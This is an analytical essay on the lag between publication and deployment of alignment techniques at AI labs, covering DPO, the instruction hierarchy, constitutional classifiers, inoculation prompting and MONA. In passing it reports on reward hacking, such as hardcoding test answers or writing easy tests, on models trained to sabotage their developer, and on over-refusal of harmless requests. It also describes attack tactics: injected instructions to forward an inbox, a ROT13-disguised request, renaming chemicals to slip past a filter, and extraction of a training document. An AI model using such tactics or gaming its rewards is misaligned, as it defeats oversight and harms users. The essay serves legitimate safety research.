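Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came from Stanford, where Rafailov and colleagues posted *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) at the end of May 2023. RLHF trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a formula for the best possible result of that second step. It let them drop the separate reward model and define an answer's reward in terms of the language model itself:

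r(A) = β × log(p_new(A) / p_old(A)).

Here p_new(A) is the probability that the model in training gives answer A, p_old(A) is its probability before this training began, and β sets how strongly training discourages drift from p_old. (The full formula has another term, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out.) Putting this reward into the 2017 formula for human choices gives a loss that developers can minimise directly. Training raises the probability of the answers people preferred relative to the ones they rejected. In the paper's experiments, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarising text and holding short dialogues, and it was much simpler to run.

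*Mixtral of experts* (2023) shows that the French developer Mistral AI released a DPO-trained model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, on 11 December 2023, so the lag between the DPO paper and its use was at most about six months. Mistral is not usually grouped with the leading labs, but its model was close to the frontier by one measure, ranking fifth of 33 at its release in *Mixtral 8x7B* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Meta (2024) announced on 18 April 2024, almost 11 months after the DPO paper, that it had used the technique in Llama 3.

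Developers seem to have adopted DPO mainly because it was convenient. Meta's researchers write in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that they chose a fairly simple procedure because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also says DPO became popular because it is easy to use. DPO may not have improved the models much. According to Interconnects' *Llama 3*, it was the only new step in Meta's alignment training since Llama 2, but most of the gains came from cleaner data.

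Mistral and Meta released their models' weights and described at least the outline of their post-training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose less, so DPO's six-month lag is weak evidence of how quickly they adopt academic work. Terminology can also hide adoption. Raschka notes that the team behind Qwen 2, a Chinese model, used DPO but called it RLHF. If a closed lab did the same, readers of its system card would think it had used a familiar in-house technique rather than DPO, which came from Stanford.

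### The instruction hierarchy

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, such as telling an AI assistant to forward the user's entire inbox, and a model that treats all text alike may obey them. This problem became more serious as companies built products on language models. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give priority to the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and to give the least weight to text from tools such as web search.

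Wallace and colleagues generated training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. They report that defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%, and that resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

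*The Instruction Hierarchy* appeared in April 2024. Three months later, on 18 July, OpenAI said in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) that the API version of its new model was the first to use the method. The announcement lists Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, among the model's leads.

This case best fits the idea that co-location speeds adoption. One of the method's developers helped lead work on the first model that used it. The method also relied on fine-tuning and RLHF, which OpenAI already ran, and it protected the businesses paying for the API. It is less clear when OpenAI decided to use it. If the company had already chosen the method for GPT-4o mini by April, the three months were the time it took to finish the model.

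The trade-offs of using such a method are easier to measure inside a lab. In later work, OpenAI further trained a version of GPT-5 mini on instruction conflicts. Its score on conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### Constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are filters that work alongside the main model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The team wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

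The filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also increased computation by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Sharma and colleagues measured that refusal rate on Claude's real traffic. Outsiders could have built similar classifiers, but they couldn't have made this measurement without access to the traffic.

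The paper came out at the end of January 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers based on it just under four months later, on 22 May. Crouse (2025) gives that date for the announcement in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also gives a rare clue to the decision date in this case. The company says there that it decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next top model after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February. So Anthropic seems to have decided after the paper came out, and the classifiers reached users within about three months of that decision. Anthropic spent some of that time reducing false alarms and paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks. But its safety policy already required stronger protection for any model that might help people make biological or chemical weapons,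 so Anthropic had created a need for the research before it made the final decision.

Anthropic tried the next version on live traffic before publishing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This helps to catch a user who has told Claude to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A linear probe, which uses much less computation than the classifier, first screens every exchange by looking for suspicious patterns in Claude's internal activations. Only the exchanges it flags go to the classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computation required.

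Before the paper appeared in January 2026, Anthropic ran this system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "shadow deployment", which normally means running a system on real traffic without changing what users see. If that is what they mean, the trial doesn't count as adoption, but if the system did block answers, Anthropic adopted it before the paper was published.

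The probes themselves took much longer to go from publication to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who were then in Montreal, as an early source for them. Anthropic's trial came about nine years later. A technique that seems to have gone straight from a lab's own research into use can include a part that academics published long before.

### Sparse autoencoders

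Sparse autoencoders allow a close to fair comparison of work inside and outside the labs, because an outside group and a team at Anthropic published much the same method within about three weeks of each other.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model's internals hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Training penalises it for reconstructing the activations badly and for using too many features at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

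Hoagy Cunningham and others working outside the frontier labs posted their paper on sparse autoencoders in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own in early October. Both groups used small models, so access to Claude gave Anthropic no obvious advantage at this stage. The outside team studied openly available models, while Anthropic trained a one-layer model for the purpose.

In 2025, Anthropic's staff used features from sparse autoencoders to help audit new Claude models before release, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The audits required autoencoders trained on Claude, which outsiders couldn't have built, so they drew most directly on Anthropic's own research.

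The lag was at most about 24 months from either paper. Anthropic's team already knew how to build the autoencoders and had access to Claude's weights, yet about a year and a half or more passed before the audits. Much of the delay probably came from making the method work on large models and finding a use for its results. The dates also can't show what would have happened without one of the papers, since Anthropic could have learned the method from the outside team.

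Cunningham then moved to Anthropic and became a joint first author of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. His move would count as migration into the labs, but his 2023 paper would still count as outside work. A company can gain expertise in a published method by hiring the person who wrote the paper, and comparing dates would not show this.

### Whether the labs' own techniques were faster

The table uses general releases and excludes closed tests. The figure for sparse autoencoders is for a release check, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

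| Technique | Origin | First paper | First known deployment | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind, building on academic work | June 2017 | InstructGPT as API default, January 2022 | 55 |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford | May 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, December 2023 | 6 |
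| Sparse autoencoders | An outside group and Anthropic, separately | September and October 2023 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | At most 24 |
| Instruction hierarchy | OpenAI | April 2024 | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 3 |
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 |

The average lags between publication and use don't settle whether techniques from the labs or from outside were adopted faster, because they depend too much on who gets credit for learning from human preferences. Leaving out sparse autoencoders, the labs' four techniques have an average lag of about 16 months, compared with 6 for the one from Stanford. If learning from human preferences is instead credited to outside research and its lag is counted from 2012, the labs' average falls to about 3 months and the outside average rises to around five years.

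Among techniques published since late 2022, when the labs had products to put them in, the labs look faster. Their three techniques reached users 3 or 4 months after publication, while DPO took 6. But this gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the dates. If OpenAI had finished the instruction hierarchy in January 2024 and then spent three months clearing the paper for publication, the method would have taken six months from completion to reach users, the same as DPO.

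Release schedules also affect the delay between publication and use. A new training method can't ship until the next model does. If a developer releases a model every four months, the average wait is two months for a method that is ready at a random time. A developer with a release coming up will seem to adopt a method quickly, wherever the idea came from.

Labs also choose research problems with their own systems in mind. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy used the message types already in its API, and Anthropic's classifiers met a requirement in its own safety policy. This could explain some of their speed, and a university could choose problems the same way if it knew what the labs needed.

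A better test would compare how long several companies took to adopt the same technique. If OpenAI adopted the instruction hierarchy after 3 months and its competitors typically took 12, the technique's usefulness couldn't explain the difference. But competitors would have to disclose when they first used a method from someone else's paper, and they have little reason to do that.

### Techniques that nobody has used yet

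The table leaves out techniques that no developer has used, and universities have probably produced many of them. The three labs had authors on at most about a tenth of the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. Many of the other papers describe attacks, tests or theory rather than techniques, but the academic methods that no developer has adopted must still far outnumber DPO.

Some of those methods will never reach a product, but others are too new to have reached one yet. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines two of the ideas above, using a variant of DPO to train a five-level instruction hierarchy. It came out in June, so by early October it was about four months old, younger than DPO was when Mistral released Mixtral. If no developer had used it by then, the only conclusion is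 that its lag will be more than four months.

This is right-censoring, which means that the observation ends before the event has had time to happen. It makes adoption of recent techniques look faster than it is, because those that will be adopted slowly aren't in the table yet. As of October 2026, only a technique published in March 2022 or earlier could show a lag as long as the 2017 paper's 55 months, and the other five techniques in the table are all more recent. The drop from years to months may be real, but some of it would appear even if nothing had changed.

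The usual remedy is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose a study tracks ten techniques. Developers adopt four of them at six months. Another three are unused and only just past six months old when the study ends. Developers adopt one of the remaining three at twelve months, and the other two are still unused then. A simple count gives an adoption rate of 50%, but it treats the three newest techniques as unadopted even though the study didn't cover their second six months. Survival analysis includes all ten techniques for the first six months, after which 60% are unused. It then includes only the three techniques observed for the full year, two-thirds of which are still unused at the end of it. Multiplying the two gives 40% unused, so the estimated adoption rate within a year is 60%.

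Applying this to alignment research would require a list of techniques, chosen regardless of whether anyone adopted them, with the origin and publication date of each. The conference papers could supply much of the list. Adoption dates would be harder to find, since labs don't always disclose the methods they use.

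## Techniques that were used before they were published

When labs do disclose the methods behind a model, the model is sometimes already in use. According to their developers, seven alignment techniques were used to train models released before or at about the same time as the technique's first full description. The longest gap between release and description was about 16 months.

A lab might publish a technique late because its staff had no time to write it up earlier. It may also have wanted to see how the technique worked with real users, which can make for a better paper, or to stop competitors from copying it. The dates don't show which reason applies, so the evidence has to come from the paper's contents and the developer's explanation. If the paper includes data from customers, that suggests waiting improved it. Competitive motives are harder to detect, because a company has little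 reason to admit to them.

### InstructGPT's year in beta

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, the models had been "in beta on the API for more than a year", according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The idea of learning from human preferences dated from 2017, but that publication was OpenAI's first full account of how it had applied the idea to InstructGPT.

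Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's API, and the company fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers per prompt for a larger set of prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings for RLHF. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

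The customer prompts used in this research came from people trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in beta in January 2021. On such prompts, people preferred InstructGPT to FLAN and T0, two models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions using mostly academic language tasks. OpenAI concluded that those tasks did not represent how people use language models. A university group could hardly have tested this in 2021, because it had no customers to supply the prompts.

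Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Fortune (2022) that beta customers much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, even though it did slightly worse on some academic benchmarks. OpenAI reduced this drop in performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. It considered the drop a barrier to adoption, since developers are less likely to use an alignment technique that makes their model worse at tasks people care about.

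InstructGPT is the best example of a paper that benefited from delayed publication. This doesn't prove that OpenAI delayed it for that benefit, since a year's lead over competitors was also useful.

OpenAI deployed the January 2021 version 12 months before the announcement, but it is unclear exactly what OpenAI was using in the meantime. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it had trained that version. It said in a footnote that the models on the API in January 2022 were trained with a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one it was describing.

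*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* appeared as a preprint in March 2022. Outsiders could already query the model through OpenAI's API, and now they could try to reproduce its training if they had a language model to start from and could pay people to rank its answers. But if their results differed from the API's, they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake or OpenAI had changed the method.

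### Teaching models when to refuse

OpenAI's later work on refusals shows less benefit from waiting to publish. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human feedback can make a model overcautious or judgmental if the people rating its answers lack precise instructions. The ratings can also go out of date when a company changes its policies.

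Rule-based rewards replace many of these human ratings with simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A separate language model scores each answer against the statements, and the scores change the reward that the model in training receives:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ is the answer's score on the first statement, and w₁ is a weight that OpenAI fits using a small set of examples. The rules depend on the request. A request for help with a violent crime should get a brief apology and a refusal, while someone who mentions self-harm should get a more sympathetic reply that still declines to give instructions. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained this way were about as safe as those trained on human feedback and refused fewer harmless requests.

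OpenAI announced rule-based rewards in July 2024 but had used them "since our GPT‑4 launch" in March 2023, 16 months earlier, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The gap is close to zero if a brief mention counts as publication, because the GPT-4 system card had already referred to rule-based reward models and their use in preventing needless refusals.

The experiments used models that OpenAI trained for the purpose, so waiting for customer data doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI had cited competition as one reason not to describe GPT-4's training in 2023, so this is the most likely of the seven cases to involve commercial secrecy. But OpenAI was still using the method in its newest model, GPT-4o mini, when it invited outsiders to try it. If OpenAI had been protecting an advantage, it gave that up while the method was still useful.

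The full account made the method easy to copy, since anyone able to fine-tune a model could write their own rules. It also let critics examine the method. OpenAI itself warned that shifting safety checks from people to an AI system could reduce human oversight and amplify the system's biases.

Rule-based rewards use a written policy to judge the model's answers, but they don't teach the model the policy itself. Deliberative alignment does. OpenAI developed it for its o-series models, which reason at length before answering. The training has four stages:

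1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model the relevant safety policy along with each of a set of prompts, and records the model's reasoning and answers.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce the reasoning.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that can see the policy.

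In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a request for untraceable payment methods by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The o1 model decoded the message, reasoned that the user was trying to get around the policy, and refused.

OpenAI wrote in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published on 20 December 2024, that it had "used deliberative alignment to align OpenAI's o-series models". Guan, Joglekar and colleagues posted the preprint, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), the same day. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September and the full o1 earlier in December. If its statement covers o1-preview, which it did not name, a model trained with the technique was released about three months before the technique was published. Otherwise, the gap was close to zero.

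"Deliberative Alignment" compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in its main results, so it evaluates a method that OpenAI had already chosen. Other developers of reasoning models could copy the procedure fairly easily because it needs no human-written answers, but they couldn't repeat o1's own training, which used OpenAI's internal policies.

OpenAI published its next change, safe-completions, on the day it released the model that used it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the approach as "introduced in GPT‑5", and the accompanying paper of the same name (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) is dated 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 was released.

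Earlier training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. That works badly when the same question could come from a fireworks technician or a bomber. Safe-completion training judges the answer rather than the request. It penalises unsafe answers by severity and rewards safe ones for being helpful, even if they only offer a safer alternative. When OpenAI asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, its older o3 model supplied the figures. GPT-5 withheld them and referred the user to the relevant safety standards and a licensed professional.

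GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so a comparison of the two can't isolate the new method's effect. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments and reports that the method made models safer and more helpful, and their mistakes less severe.

OpenAI had again settled on the method before publishing it, since it had to choose the method before it finished training GPT-5. Publishing on release day let outsiders test the model from the start knowing how OpenAI had meant it to behave, but gave them no chance to object to the method before the model reached users.

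### Claude's character and constitution

Anthropic used character training in Claude 3, released in March 2024, three months before it published an account of the technique. "Claude 3 was the first model where we added 'character training'", the company wrote that June in *Claude's Character* (2024).

Character training is a variant of constitutional AI. Anthropic's staff write a list of traits, such as open-mindedness or a willingness to disagree. Claude invents user messages to which a trait is relevant and writes several replies guided by the traits. It then ranks the replies by how well they fit the traits, and training uses these rankings in place of human feedback. Claude generates all the data, although researchers check how each trait changes its behaviour.

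Anthropic said it was describing character training because people had taken an interest in Claude 3's personality. It writes that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and that character training might be part of the reason, but the post includes no experiments or measurements. The release of Claude 3 therefore gave Anthropic a reason to publish without adding much evidence, and the post is best read as an account of a decision Anthropic had already made.

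Disclosure let outsiders argue with Anthropic's choices. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously trained models to say they were not sentient or to avoid the subject. For Claude 3, it used a trait that describes the question as uncertain. Critics could now dispute that choice without guessing whether Claude had picked up its answer from the internet.

Anthropic published the first version of Claude's constitution in May 2023 but later found that Claude struggled to apply the document's instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Its replacement is a long text that explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

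The public first saw part of Claude's new constitution because a model had memorised it. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce a long description of its own values (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning, or training on examples). WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) also quotes her as saying that Anthropic was still revising the text and intended to release it in full.

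Anthropic published the constitution on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*), about two months after it was first used. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, a post shared by two Anthropic employees, the final version contains almost all of the text Weiss found but is more than twice as long. Weiss's text is likely to be closer to what Anthropic used in training, so it is probably the better comparison for someone studying how Opus 4.5 turned out.

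Askell's statement suggests that Anthropic had settled on training Claude this way but hadn't finished the text. Competition is a poor explanation for the delay, because the company waived its copyright on the document. Weiss's discovery may have sped up publication.

### Inoculation prompting

When a model learns to program by reinforcement learning, it earns a reward if its code passes a set of tests. It may learn to cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model that learns it can start to misbehave in unrelated situations too. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to cheat to the training prompts. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so training does less to make the model cheat in general. The model no longer gets the instruction once it is deployed.

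Two teams described inoculation prompting in October 2025. The team that proposed the name, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), worked outside the frontier labs, at University College London, McGill University, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals.

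Fine-tuning a model on insecure code tends to make it express hostile views about people when discussing other subjects. In one experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, the second team (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four sets of flawed training data, including maths answers that always agreed with the user's guess. Most of the team were not permanent Anthropic staff, and several of these were Anthropic Fellows or in MATS, but two authors were Anthropic employees. In its summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, the team doesn't mention that the company already trained Claude this way.

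A month after the October papers, Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had used inoculation prompting on many of its coding tasks "since the training of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4". It released those two models in May 2025, five months before the papers and six months before the disclosure.

Wichers and colleagues studied the technique only in supervised fine-tuning and suggested future work on reinforcement learning, though they cited another new paper that had tried it there. Anthropic was already using the technique in reinforcement learning for its products. The fellows who co-wrote the paper may not have known this.

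This case is better evidence than most that co-location speeds adoption, because it suggests when the technique would otherwise have become available. If Anthropic had waited for Tan and colleagues' paper, no Claude model could have used the technique before October 2025. Developing it in-house got it to users at least five months sooner, unless Anthropic's staff had heard of the idea informally from people outside the company.

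How much users gained is less clear. Anthropic reports in the system card that Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 14% of a set of especially tempting coding tasks, while Opus 4.5 never did. But Anthropic used inoculation prompting for both models, so the improvement must have come from something else or from changes in how Anthropic applied the technique.

The papers let outsiders copy inoculation prompting and learn about its weaknesses. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the wider misbehaviour in a model they had inoculated. Wichers and colleagues found that the technique sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that its benefits could shrink with longer training. Anthropic may have checked Claude for these problems privately, but people using Claude that summer didn't know to look for them.

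The October papers didn't need evidence from Claude's users, so waiting for it doesn't explain the delay. Competition also seems an unlikely reason, since Anthropic supported research that made the method public. The papers came out after Anthropic had made its decision, but that decision may have had little effect on their timing.

### The lags compared

The table uses the first full description, even if an earlier document mentioned the technique.

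| Technique | First known use | First full description | Lag in months | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training | Beta version, January 2021 | January 2022 | −12 | Evidence from users improved the paper |
| Rule-based rewards | GPT-4, March 2023 | July 2024 | −16 | Settled decision, perhaps held back from competitors |
| Character training | Claude 3, March 2024 | June 2024 | −3 | Settled decision |
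| Deliberative alignment | o1-preview, September 2024, or o1, December 2024 | December 2024 | −3 or 0 | Settled decision |
| Inoculation prompting | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 2025 | October 2025 | −5 | Settled decision |
| Safe completions | GPT-5, August 2025 | August 2025 | 0 | Settled decision, published without delay |
| Claude's new constitution | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | January 2026 | −2 | Settled decision, unfinished text |

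OpenAI described InstructGPT's training on the day it made the models the default, so the lag between use and publication would be zero if only general releases counted. Including the beta makes sense because customers were already using the models and their prompts went into the research.

In most of these cases, the lab decided to use the technique before outsiders learned the details. Only the InstructGPT paper clearly drew on what happened between the technique's first use and its publication. There is no direct evidence that either company held back one of these papers for competitive reasons, but the dates and papers would look much the same if it had.

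### What a late paper is good for

One could object that these delays hardly matter, because alignment research builds up over years and a paper published a few months late can still be useful. Several of the cases support this. For example, Stanford's DPO came out 14 months after the InstructGPT preprint and simplified the same kind of training.

Character training has also led to outside research. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes an experiment on GPT-4.1 using an open version of the method. The procedure compares a model's replies with and without a list of character traits, then uses DPO to make the first kind more likely. The experiment examines whether this training makes a model explain its motives, as Claude 3 Opus often does, and whether that might help keep it aligned.

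Without Anthropic's 2024 post, outside researchers would have had little reason to connect Claude 3's behaviour with character training. Anthropic has kept the details of its procedure private, so a result from the open version might not apply to Claude. The missing details are a bigger obstacle for outside researchers than the three-month delay in publication.

Late publication can also help people judge safety checks that a lab already relies on. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly, then tested the company's existing pre-release audit on them and on two harmless models. The audit flagged all three saboteurs and neither of the harmless models.

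Outsiders still lack the paper during the delay, and how much that matters depends partly on how long the technique stays in use. OpenAI used rule-based rewards for 16 months before explaining them in full, then introduced safe completions 13 months later. If safe completions replaced rule-based rewards entirely, which OpenAI hasn't said, outsiders could examine the full method for less than half the time it was in use.

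### The techniques that stay hidden

Negative lags are certainly more common than the table suggests, because it includes only techniques whose use became public. Inoculation prompting is in the table because one sentence on page 105 of a system card disclosed its use. Without that sentence, it would look like a promising idea from October 2025 that no lab had adopted. The new constitution would be missing from the table if Weiss had not found the text in Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic had not published it.

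Recent cases are especially likely to be missing. Suppose a lab starts using ten techniques in the same month, publishes four of them after 3 months and two after 16 months, and never publishes the rest. A researcher who checks after a year will find four of the ten, with an average lag of minus 3 months. A year later, the researcher will find six of the ten, with an average lag of about minus 7 months.

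## What people inside the labs say about getting safety work adopted

Some people who work at the labs have described in detail what happens between a safety method working in an experiment and a lab putting it into a product, which publication and release dates can't show. Their accounts may be biased, because they have employers, and often their own decisions, to defend.

### The case for working next to the model

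Anthropic made the fullest case for co-location in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It gave four reasons for thinking that safety researchers need large models, though it accepted that small ones could in principle be enough. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some methods, such as constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, because they worry most about future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence.

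Anthropic thought it had to build AI systems in-house, because querying a model through an API was not enough for work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also wanted an organisation that knew how to get new safety research into real systems "as quickly as possible".

Access to models has become a weaker reason to join a lab since 2023, because outsiders can fine-tune and examine downloadable models not far behind the best closed ones. The chance to get research into real systems has held up better as a reason, since only Anthropic can change how it trains Claude.

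Anthropic acknowledged that safety research at the frontier could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. But *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. On that view, a shortage of computing power or a botched pretraining run also sets back safety, and almost anything that keeps Anthropic competitive can be justified on safety grounds.

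In *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the company didn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, which he thinks strongly favour faster progress. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic publishes.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, put more weight on implementation while recruiting in early 2025. He argued that Google DeepMind was one of the most likely places to develop AGI, so it was especially important to have safeguards working there. Developing the safeguards also let Google describe them in its public safety framework, which could influence policy and other companies.

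Shah preferred projects that Google would eventually want to use or that only a frontier lab could do. For other important work, he was more likely to suggest outside collaboration or mentoring. About ten members of his team had supervised around 50 outside researchers over the previous year, and that work produced about 25 papers.

Shah was trying to attract applicants, so he had an incentive to stress the benefits of joining. But he also admitted that experiments took longer at Google than they had during his PhD, mainly because they used far more computing power. For early work on small models, his team tried to use tools from outside Google.

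### One model and a hundred constraints

In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Shah argued that knowing how to align a model isn't enough. He said the lab's managers also have to choose the right methods, and the lab needs the practical skill to apply them. He explained why this is difficult in a second 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Shah emphasised that he was speaking for himself and not for Google.

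Google has to produce Gemini as a single set of weights on a single serving stack, the system that runs the model for users. Shah estimates that this one product must meet about a hundred requirements, including following instructions, behaving safely, responding quickly and working in several languages. The requirements interact, so a change meant to make Gemini safer can make it worse at something nobody thought to check.

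A researcher can train a copy of a model to refuse more dangerous requests, measure the improvement and write a paper. Before Google can use the same training in Gemini, someone has to check whether it also makes the model worse at, say, Hindi or long programming tasks. That takes time, so Google can make only a few safety changes at once, although Shah says many would help. OpenAI ran into similar trade-offs with InstructGPT and in its later work on conflicting instructions.

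Filters outside the model avoid much of this difficulty. When Google finds a safety problem in a released model, it mostly leaves the weights alone. Staff can aim a filter at particular prompts and update it much more easily than the weights. But Shah warned that filters can't solve everything. A filter can block instructions for making a weapon, for example, but it can't teach a model to recognise when it is unsure.

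Shah's team can advise against a release, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it. Shah raises problems with his manager, Anca Dragan, who can recommend against a launch if she agrees. Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind as head of safety, now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage where most alignment techniques are applied. Her move from Berkeley may therefore have done more to get safety work adopted than a count of researchers joining labs would suggest.

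As a manager at Google, Shah has an interest in attributing slow progress to engineering rather than a lack of will. The two are hard to separate, because the number of safety changes Google can make also depends on how many people it assigns to them and how long it is willing to delay a launch. Shah acknowledged that his team can ask for more time to run safety tests, but only up to a point.

### A method from Shah's own team

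Even a method invented inside the lab may not be used right away. Shah's team developed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. For example, a model learning to program might write easy tests, then write bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this because the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier decision to write easy tests.

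MONA trains each step separately. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, judges how useful the tests are likely to be, and the reward for the later code doesn't affect how the model is trained to write them. The model therefore gains nothing by making the tests easy, even if the overseer wouldn't have noticed. MONA also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, though having the model explain its plan can reduce this problem.

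When Wiblin asked whether companies might soon use MONA in frontier models, Shah answered, "I think plausibly." The method matters only when developers train models on long tasks with many steps, which he said had really started only that year. It also needs much more human input. Shah described the use of his own team's method only as a possibility, though he may not have been free to discuss how Google was training its next model.

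Working inside a lab therefore gives safety researchers access to frontier models, but they still have to get their methods integrated into those models. A university group can't train Gemini with MONA. Shah's team works for the company that can, but it still has to show that the method is worth the resources it requires and won't make the model worse in other ways.

The team's hiring has changed as a result. Over the previous year or two, Shah had come to need more people who wanted to "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. The work now involves more software engineering, although building good tests still takes research skill. The team could therefore publish fewer papers while its work is adopted faster.

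### When early use is a mistake

A lab can adopt a safety idea too soon. Two or three years before the interview, some researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. Shah said opinion had since moved towards removing it. A model might learn from such writing how to act like a malicious AI or evade the safeguards its developers planned to use. Shah gave this as a reason for companies not to make binding commitments.

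Release checks are easier to introduce because they don't change the model's weights. Shah said an evaluation is good enough to guide decisions long before it is good enough to publish. One cybersecurity test was important in Google's decision that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a critical level of capability, but the safety report gave no numerical results for it because the team still expected to change the test.

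Wiblin suggested that it might look convenient for a lab to clear a model using a test it considers not good enough to describe. Shah replied that outsiders would learn little from a score alone and would need the detail of an academic paper to check the decision properly. He would rather have independent auditors examine the questions and the lab's grading of the answers.

Some negative lags have an innocent explanation. A lab may start using a test while its staff are still improving it, then publish it once it is stable. But a lab that wanted to hide an awkward result could give the same explanation, and only someone with access to the test could tell the difference.

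### OpenAI's promise of computing power

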